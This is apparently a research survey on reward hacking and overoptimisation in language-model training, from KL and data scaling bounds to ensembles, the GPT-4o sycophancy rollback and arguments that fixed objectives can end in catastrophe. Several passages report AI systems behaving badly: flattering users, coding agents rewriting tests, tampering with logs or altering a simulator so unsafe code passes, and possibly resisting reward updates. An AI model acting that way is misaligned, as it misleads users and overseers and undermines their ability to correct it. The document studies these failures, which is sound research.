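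Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of this divergence is unnecessary. Under the best policy for a given KL penalty, the change in any reward, including the true one, equals its covariance across the starting policy's outputs with the weights exp(r/β), rescaled to average 1. Developers can estimate this covariance from samples before training. In the example of outputs A, B and C above, the true reward's covariance turns negative once the penalty is so weak that the policy mostly produces C. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while three common training methods, including direct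 preference optimisation, fell well short.

### How far more comparisons help

The missing formula for data matters in practice, because developers choose both how many comparisons to buy and how hard to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the two choices together. In their theoretical model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution, which we can measure in standard deviations from its mean. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, and they picked those pairs without knowing how good the answers were or which prompt would come up. If a policy has a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that ignores the rewards, then

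average gain ≤ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof runs one short calculation twice. It relies on a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy. Take f = t × R, where R is the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. The starting policy pays no attention to rewards, so under it R is standard normal and exp(tR) averages exp(t²/2). This gives

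t × gain ≤ K + t²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K), which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, leaves a gain of at most √(2K).

The data limit comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Nobody has learned anything about the other answers, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, then, a policy picks the best relevant answer among the compared ones. Call its reward Z, and let Z be 0 if there is no such answer or if all of them are below average. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(tR) over all the relevant compared answers. There are at most 2pM of these on average, each contributing exp(t²/2), so exp(tZ) averages at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²/2). The exponential function curves upwards, which means that exp(t × average Z) is no larger than the average of exp(tZ). Taking logarithms gives

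t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the gain is at most √(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits hold, so the gain cannot exceed the lower one.

Suppose pM is 300. The data then allow a gain of at most √(2 log 601), or about 3.6 standard deviations. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit to only about 3.8, and raising it from 3.6 to 4.6 would take about 59 times as much data. The policy needs a KL divergence of at least 6.4 to reach the limit of 3.6, which corresponds to picking the best of roughly 1,600 answers. Further optimisation can't raise that limit. Doubling the data justifies only 0.69 more KL divergence, or picking from about twice as many answers.

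Using the same comparisons more cleverly cannot beat this bound, because the proof covers every way a policy could use them. Aouad and colleagues also show that developers can get close to it. The developers compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals the full ranking of those answers, and the policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant one. When K and the amount of data are both large, the gain from this scheme is within a factor of √2 of the bound. A similar scheme works with noisy labels if the developers rank each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins.

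The ceiling levels off as K grows, but the true reward in Gao's experiment eventually fell. In the theoretical model, a fall can be avoided if each proxy score is the best estimate of an answer's true reward given the comparisons. The scores are then right on average for whatever answers the policy picks, so optimising them does no harm. The downturn suggests that trained proxies give some answers higher scores than the comparisons justify.

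To test the predicted effect of data, the team used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts came from conversations on a public site where people compare chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the team paired these answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any number of answers.

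This peak grew almost exactly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxies under best-of-n, a curve of that form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all three sizes, it explained between 97% and 99% with noiseless labels, and between about 95% and 96% when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

There is strong evidence that growth is slow, but weaker evidence that it follows a square root. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the main test and fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxies with noisy labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises by only 40% over the range in the experiment. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests did favour the square root.

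The experiment also differs from the proof, in which a comparison is informative only about the two answers in it. The proxies in the experiment chose among new answers to new prompts, so all of their success came from generalising. The probability p is meant to represent this generalisation, but nobody knows its value for a real reward model. Developers can therefore use the law to work out how much further to optimise when they double their data, but not where to stop in the first place. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

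### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If some of a proxy's scores are overconfident, a natural remedy is to train several reward models and rely less on their scores for an output when those scores disagree. Suppose three reward models score one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another 1.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Both answers average 0.8. A pessimistic rule that uses the lowest score ranks the first answer higher, by 0.7 to 0.3. A milder rule that subtracts some multiple of the variance from the average also ranks the first answer higher.

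Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Under best-of-n, with up to 12,500 answers, both pessimistic rules eliminated overoptimisation, while plain averaging still overoptimised when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

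These conditions favoured an ensemble because the experimenters reversed labels at random, which left no consistent mistake for all five proxies to learn. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used real human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. For each task, they turned every language model into five reward models, and all 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more, but they also tended to overrate the answers the others chose. So ensembles with varied pretraining worked better than ensembles that varied only the later training, and both beat single reward models.

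Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Every member of the ensemble favoured these features, so disagreement between members couldn't reveal the problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that a policy trained on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the reward models are right on average, but that adding members doesn't remove errors they all share. The paper also shows why a shared error gets worse under stronger optimisation, where the penalty β is smaller. If every reward model overrates an output by 1, the error multiplies the output's weight, before rescaling, by about 7 when β = 0.5 and about 148 when β = 0.2.

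A more recent method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), reduces a reward when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value and also when annotators disagree about its reward. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, and Singha also tested it on simulated walking robots. But the annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. A shared preference for long answers would violate that assumption, because the reward models and annotators could all be confident and mistaken.

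### Penalising where a policy goes

Another approach is to accept that the proxy is wrong in unfamiliar situations and try to keep the policy out of them. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, defines a proxy as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a starting policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the starting policy. This definition distinguishes a good proxy that fails under optimisation from a reward that was never related to the goal, and it doesn't count mediocre results as hacking if they improve on the starting policy.

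In one example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true reward depends on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy that optimised average speed used its cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

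Let r be the correlation between the two rewards, and measure each in standard deviations under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the distribution of states and actions the policy visits has moved. It is the average probability ratio minus 1, so, like Rényi divergence, it penalises visits to rare situations much more severely than KL divergence does. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, the lower bound would be −0.25, so the formula would no longer guarantee any improvement.

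The usual penalty in RLHF compares the actions that the trained policy and the starting policy would choose in the same state. Over many steps, small differences in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy trained on a proxy reward that included the cost of insulin gave slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions stayed close to the starting policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states each policy visits would detect this difference.

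The team tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. The table gives the true reward for some of the policies, with rewards for traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better, so −1.15 is better than −2.28.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
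| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

In the traffic and glucose simulations, the χ² penalty recovered about 85% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward, but in pandemic control it recovered only 11%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the state is just the prompt, so penalising visited states is the same as penalising actions. The language model's small gain over the KL penalty therefore comes only from using χ² instead of KL, and it is within the variation between runs. The method should matter more for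 agents that take many steps.

### Reward models in use

Developers of deployed systems have no gold score with which to detect when the true reward has peaked. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

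In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A few days later, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

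Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. Asking users whether they liked the model was a weak check on a reward that came partly from users' ratings, since a taste for agreement would raise both. The episode fits the account of overoptimisation well, but it isn't a controlled test, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. The ratings also don't show whether the policy had found what users already liked or had begun to influence their state of mind, as policies trained on user feedback have learned to do in simulations.

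Sycophancy is a known weakness of learned rewards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful. Ensembles and larger datasets do little to correct this bias, because the added reward models and judgements would share it.

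Reward models also respond to details that should make no difference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tried to reverse a reward model's correct rankings of paired answers without changing the answers' content. In one method, GPT-4o rephrased the words that most affected the scores, up to 15 times, until the ranking flipped. Another method added a stock warning to the better answer and a stock endorsement to the worse one. For example, the reward model at first correctly ranked 2 August 1776 above 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The ranking flipped after the experimenters added a sentence calling the 4 July answer helpful and safe, and a warning that the other answer might be harmful or misleading.

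The strongest reward model in the study, with 8 billion parameters, reversed 41.0% of its correct rankings on a set of safety comparisons after rephrasing and 36.0% after the added sentences. A model trained specifically for safety did worse, at 53.2% and 76.0%. The experimenters kept searching until they found a version that reversed the ranking or ran out of attempts, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary rewording would change a ranking. A person might reasonably mark down an answer that carries a warning about itself, so the added sentences are a less convincing test than the rephrasing. The search makes the results relevant to training, because a policy in training also tries many wordings and keeps those that score well, although it sees only the scores and not which words produced them.

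The researchers then trained a small correction on the reward model's internal activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the correction restored 81.3% of the safety rankings that the added sentences had reversed, but only 20.5% of those that rephrasing had reversed. It restored 68.7% when the added sentences were of a kind it had not been trained on.

### Learned rewards and software tests in late 2026

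By late 2026, how well researchers could handle reward hacking depended on where the reward came from. For learned rewards, they could quantify and delay overoptimisation, but they had no method that removed the errors that reward models share. Replacing human judges with AI ones makes comparisons cheaper but does not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that the policy then learns to score well with another model and can exploit that model's blind spots.

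Programs that check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code avoid some of these difficulties. They don't favour flattery or length, and they don't become unreliable because an answer is unusual. But they check only what their programmers thought to check. Wang and colleagues describe models that guess the right answer and invent the reasoning, and coding agents that rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, cites cases collected by the independent evaluator METR in which leading models exploited visible test cases or the scoring system instead of doing the task. The review presents these as examples from particular tasks, and they don't show how common the behaviour is.

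The results on KL divergence and the number of comparisons concern errors in a fitted function, so they don't apply to a test that an agent can edit. An agent that rewrites a test changes the reward itself, rather than finding an output that the reward overrates. Developers can prevent this hack by stopping the agent from editing the tests, and they can add tests for shortcuts they discover. They have no such direct way to patch a reward model that gives higher scores for a confident tone.

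### The limits of a gold model

A gold model is itself a reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack theirs too, so they did not train their language model on the gold reward, as they had in the other environments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their experiment, which measures the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people intended. The labels and intentions differ when labellers choose answers that only appear to be right.

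The design also assumes the first of the two diagnoses. A gold model gives the same answer the same score throughout training, whatever the policy does, but a person who has talked to an assistant for months might come to score that answer differently. Because the experimenters fix the true reward before training begins, experiments of this kind can measure how quickly a proxy departs from it, but they can't detect preference drift or a policy's influence on what people want.

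## Whether a fixed objective can be safe for a very capable system

The policies in the gold-model experiments had modest abilities, and a system that understood its environment thoroughly could find many more of a proxy's errors. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed reward for outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, unless the reward carries an enormous amount of information about what people want.

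### Harm through competence

An earlier example by the same researchers shows how skill can make things worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a system that starts in a waiting state, where it receives no reward. Each attempt to leave has a small chance of success, say 1 in 15. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step, and from there it can move to a goal with a reward of 20 before returning to the waiting state. A system that always tries to move averages a reward of about 1.1 per step, compared with about 0.5 for one that flips a coin at each step to decide whether to move or stay.

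Suppose a reward model gives the intermediate state +2 instead of −1. This might happen because people choose that state to reach the goal, and the model scores it as if they valued it for its own sake. The best policy under this proxy enters the intermediate state and stays there, which earns 2 per step, compared with 1.3 for always moving. The policy's true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible and far worse than that of the coin-flipping policy.

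*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a more realistic case, in which a coding agent is asked to reduce power outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator that tests its code so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent could not do this. Designers can usually patch a reward to prevent a particular failure they know about, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

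In this model, an outcome is a complete record of what the system observes, and the true reward assigns each outcome a value. The designer fixes a proxy reward before the system learns about its environment. The system then learns how likely each policy is to produce each outcome and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare two levels of performance. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment. The primordial value is what a fully informed system achieves when its proxy contains no information about people's preferences. They consider worlds where the contemporary value is much higher.

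This is plausible because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, and random actions seldom disturb it much. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a follow-up from November, gives an example from Minecraft, a game in which players build structures out of blocks. An agent acting at random would hardly affect a player's city, but a skilled agent that wanted the blocks for something else might dismantle it. The follow-up compares this to people cutting down a rainforest without any wish to harm the animals.

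### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for actions

"Consequentialist" here means that the reward depends only on outcomes, however the system brought them about. This restriction matters because a designer who could reward actions could reward doing nothing, which would secure roughly the contemporary value without any information about people's preferences. A reward for outcomes can't do this in the model, because the designer doesn't know which outcome doing nothing would lead to.

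The boundary between the two is not sharp. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a utility function can include concerns such as fairness and justice, which philosophers call consequentialising. In the same way, a designer could include a log of the system's actions in the outcome, so that a reward for doing nothing would count as a reward for outcomes. But the primordial value is based on the best proxy that carries no information about preferences. If that proxy could reward doing nothing, the primordial value would rise to about the contemporary value, and the gap that the argument relies on would disappear.

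The argument therefore applies best to rewards for results, such as fewer outages, higher profits or passed tests. Rewarding actions has its own drawback, since the judge must know which actions are good. People would often want a very capable system because they don't know which actions are good.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Suppose the designer wants an expected true reward of at least s, a safety threshold somewhere between the primordial and contemporary values. Theorem 1 of the March paper gives a lower limit on the information that the proxy must carry about the true reward:

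information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(s ‖ b)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable system could bring about that particular outcome if it tried. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and b:

D(s ‖ b) = s × log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) × log₂[(1 − s)/(1 − b)]

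Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem. Every outcome is either safe, worth 1, or unsafe, worth 0. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and one in a million is attainable, both at random. This is like giving each outcome one of a million colours at random, then drawing one colour and making only outcomes of that colour attainable. The designer doesn't know the colour when fixing the proxy, but the system does, and it chooses the outcome of that colour with the highest proxy reward. The proxy therefore determines a million choices, one for each colour, and the system uses one of them.

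To reach a threshold of 0.5, half of these picks must be safe on average. A blind pick is safe only 1% of the time. By a standard inequality, raising that chance to 50% requires at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or about 2.3 bits, of information about the true reward. Outcomes of different colours have independent rewards, so knowing about red outcomes doesn't help with blue ones, and the bits required for each colour add up.

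The designer can't save information by concentrating on some colours. Making half the picks certain to be safe takes 6.6 bits for each of those picks, or 3.3 bits per colour overall, compared with 2.3 if every pick is equally likely to be safe. Because D curves upwards, uneven chances of safety never need less information than equal chances with the same average. A million colours therefore need at least 2.3 million bits. The general theorem uses the same idea but allows for other rewards and for outcomes that depend partly on chance.

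With a threshold of 0.5, the minimum depends on b and p as follows:

| Highest attainability (p) | b = 0.01 | b = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | 9 bits |
| One in a million | 0.29 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

The requirement grows less than fourfold if b is ten thousand times smaller, but a millionfold if outcomes are a million times less attainable, so the argument depends mainly on attainability.

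### When the requirement is prohibitive

A proxy of 0.29 megabytes would be smaller than many photographs, and one of 290 gigabytes would fit on an ordinary hard disk. The difficulty is getting that much information about people's preferences. A choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so the smaller proxy's 2.3 million bits require at least 2.3 million choices. At four seconds each, that is about 2,600 hours of work, which any large developer could afford. The larger proxy, needed at one in a trillion, would take more than a million working years. But comparisons aren't the only source of information. Reward models usually start as language models, which have already learned a good deal from their training text about what people want.

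Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the preferred ones are unattainable. But the theorem counts the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe a particular one. In the toy problem, D reaches a terabyte only if fewer than one outcome in 2 to the power of 16 trillion is safe.

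Fractions that small are conceivable. A Minecraft world of a billion cells with 440 possible contents per cell has 440 to the power of a billion states, and almost all of them are jumbles. But we can't infer how rare safe outcomes are from the length of an outcome's description, so the estimate in terabytes needs a separate argument.

### Can the proxy generalise?

Attainabilities of one in a million are easy to find. If an outcome includes the results of 20 coin flips that the system can't influence, no outcome has an attainability above about one in a million, and with 40 flips the limit is about one in a trillion. But if nobody cares how the coins land, a proxy that assigns the right reward to one sequence can assign the right reward to all of them. Theorem 1 doesn't account for this because it assumes that rewards for different outcomes are independent.

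Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version. They sort outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, but p is now the chance of reaching the most attainable group. In the coin example, all the sequences belong to one group, so the coins no longer reduce attainability.

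They reply that grouping may not help much when the uncertainty is about how the environment works rather than about chance events. If similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no more likely to be attainable than any one of its members. The strength of this reply depends on how closely the outcomes' attainability is linked. If each of 1,000 outcomes has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and they are attainable only together, the requirement in the earlier example remains 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand, and 2,300 bits may be enough.

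A broad group such as "the power grid runs normally all year" includes a huge variety of outcomes, and a very capable system could probably reach at least one of them. The bound could be tiny if people's preferences mostly distinguish broad groups like this, but it could still be very large if small differences within such groups can be disastrous. The paper describes its version of generalisation as extreme and leaves more realistic ones to future work.

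The theorem also assumes that the range of attainable outcomes is unrelated to what people want. The November paper gives several reasons why the world reflects human preferences. People have improved it and still do, and evolution has adapted them to it, as with their need for oxygen. These reasons don't directly contradict the theorem, because ordinary policies can lead to good outcomes even when the full range of attainable outcomes is unrelated to preferences. But hospitals, roads and laws may make good futures easier to reach than bad ones, in which case the assumption fails. This objection is weaker for a system so capable that it can reach almost any outcome.

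### Fixing the reward in advance

The designer needs so much information largely because the proxy must be chosen before the colour is known. If the designer knew the colour first, they would need one good pick instead of a million, and the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest continually updating the reward while the system operates. The designer could comment on the system's behaviour, and the system could ask about outcomes it was unsure of or learn about people's preferences from the environment. In the model, for example, ordinary policies tend to lead to good outcomes, which is a clue to what people want, but a system with a fixed reward has no reason to use it.

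They do not prove that updating would prevent catastrophe, and they say it is an open question under what conditions it would. A system may also have reasons to resist an update that would lower its score under the current reward. Cross and colleagues raise this concern about utility maximisers in general.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to present systems. Marklund and colleagues say it covers any objective that current industrial methods produce. But they acknowledge developers often stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters, so the system isn't explicitly maximising a reward while people use it. Some researchers worry that such a system might behave as if it were. The paper leaves open when frozen systems are safe.

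### The case for limiting capability

If the danger comes from optimising a crude proxy too well, a weaker optimiser may be better. Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that even a proxy with very little information can be useful when optimised weakly. The system starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best without any knowledge of the environment. It then shifts towards those with higher expected proxy reward, using the same exponential weighting that a KL penalty produces in RLHF. λ measures optimisation pressure and corresponds to 1/β.

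The theorem holds if some of the starting policies are in fact better than others. However small the information limit, there is then a proxy within that limit and a positive λ that together give an expected true reward above the contemporary value. To prove it, Marklund and colleagues set the proxy to η times the true reward plus random noise, where η is a small positive number. Making η smaller reduces the information as far as one likes. As λ rises from zero, the noise cancels out on average at first, and the expected true reward rises at the rate

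η × average variance of the starting policies' true values

For example, suppose two policies are worth 0.8 and 0.4, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives an expected value of 0.6, with a variance of 0.04. With η = 0.1, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate of 0.004 per unit of λ, so a λ of 0.1 raises it by only about 0.0004. The theorem guarantees only some improvement, which may be tiny, although Marklund and colleagues describe the results of the right limit as "valuable outcomes". The theorem also doesn't specify which λ a developer should choose.

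Developers already limit optimisation by penalising distance from a starting policy and by stopping training early. The paper interprets both methods as restricting what the system learns about its environment. A restricted system may be unable to do some of the things that would make it valuable, and the paper describes reducing risk without this loss as an open problem.

Cross and colleagues also favour limits on optimisation, for a different reason. They prove that in a continuous world a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even slight inaccuracy. They build one by adding a spike to the true reward at the worst state, too narrow for the test to detect. Like their railway result, this shows only that such a proxy exists, and they admit that it is unnatural. Theorem 1 avoids this weakness by measuring a design's average performance over possible preferences, but it needs the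 strong independence assumptions.

One design Cross and colleagues suggest is a quantilizer, which chooses at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the highest-rated one. If their railway example had ten switches instead of two, a proxy could rate one setting that causes a crash above the other 1,023. A maximiser would always choose that setting, while a quantilizer that picks evenly from the top 10% would choose it about 1% of the time. That is much safer but still far too dangerous for a railway, and a quantilizer helps less if the proxy overrates many bad options.

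### What counts as a catastrophe

The November paper replaces the reference points for judging how bad an outcome is. An early version of the March paper used the performance of a maximally competent system with a goal unrelated to human preferences as a reference point. The authors now consider that definition problematic because it depends on what such a system would do in a particular environment, which is far from obvious.

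The new definition uses two other values. The baseline value is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a course of events that is independent of people's preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. Performance is η-catastrophic, where η is now a number from 0 to 1, if

performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

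η measures how much of the difference between the two values the system destroys. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but its η is close to zero.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. People want the state to be near one square and far from another. They have already moved it towards the first and would continue to do so without the system. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from expected further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. A system that lowers expected performance to 3.9 destroys half of the baseline value, so it is 0.5-catastrophic.

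In Minecraft, a 12-character program can describe a uniform choice among all possible worlds. A program that short almost certainly couldn't describe a pleasant city, or a city full of giant spider-shaped buildings for a designer who fears spiders. The orthogonal value therefore represents the loss of everything people have built, without the deliberate cruelty of a worst-case measure, which Cross and colleagues use as their standard for full catastrophe. The new definition depends somewhat on the programming language, because someone could invent a language where the ideal city has the shortest description, but the authors dismiss such languages as pathological.

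The change makes catastrophe easier to define but doesn't make it more or less likely. Under the independence assumptions of Theorem 1, any outcome chosen without regard to preferences has the same expected reward, so the old and new low reference points are the same. Without those assumptions, someone would still have to show that a capable system with a poor proxy ends up near the orthogonal value.

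The definition also uses average performance, so it can miss rare disasters. On the grid, a design with a 10% chance of reducing the value to 0 and a 90% chance of raising it to 10 has an expected value of 9. Because this is above the baseline, the design isn't catastrophic to any degree under the definition, even though one deployment in ten would lose everything.

The November paper assumes that the designer could write down the true reward given enough time. If people's preferences changed while the system was operating, the baseline and orthogonal values would depend on which preferences one used to calculate them.

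## What people's choices reveal about their preferences

Even if a person's true reward never changed, a system could not observe it directly. This partial observability limits the system rather than the person judging. The system can observe only behaviour, such as which answer a person picks, what a reader clicks on or where a driver steers. Someone who picks the worse of two answers may have unusual tastes or may have misread the question, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

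### Telling wants from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. It needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's actions follow from what they want. In RLHF, the Bradley–Terry formula is the behavioural model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked how much a system could learn without such an assumption.

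Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes, and an observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Someone who usually loses at chess may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at losing, or not care and move the pieces out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help. Every possible reward function still fits, because some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour.

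When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of planner and reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule. Another is that they want, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. A third is that they want to avoid what they are doing and always fail. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation needs more detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong the effect is in each case.

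Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex, and their measure of simplicity depends somewhat on the programming language. Another of their results doesn't depend on this claim. Any sensible pair of planner and reward function has a counterpart in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs back before acting. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and the counterpart's program is barely longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

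Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, and that the observer cannot learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they presumably share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions would be enough, given plenty of data.

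### What a modest assumption recovers

One weak assumption is that, in every situation, people are more likely to take a best action than a worse one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies a system that interprets people's choices using the Boltzmann model, which extends Bradley–Terry to any number of actions. The model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value includes later consequences. The paper shows that even if people don't follow this formula, the system learns a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. This assumption rules out the sign-reversed explanation, in which people would take the worst actions most often.

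The guarantee covers only the best policies. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 to someone, who takes them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time because the third is a bad habit. The system will correctly rank the first action highest, but it will rank the third above the second and choose the third if the first becomes unavailable. For the system to rank every policy correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β. A model that assumes people always act optimally would have to be exactly right.

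People also don't always favour the best action. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several kinds of irrational behaviour. Some made rewards easier to infer, provided the system modelled the irrationality correctly. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The Boltzmann model can explain this only if the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

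### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

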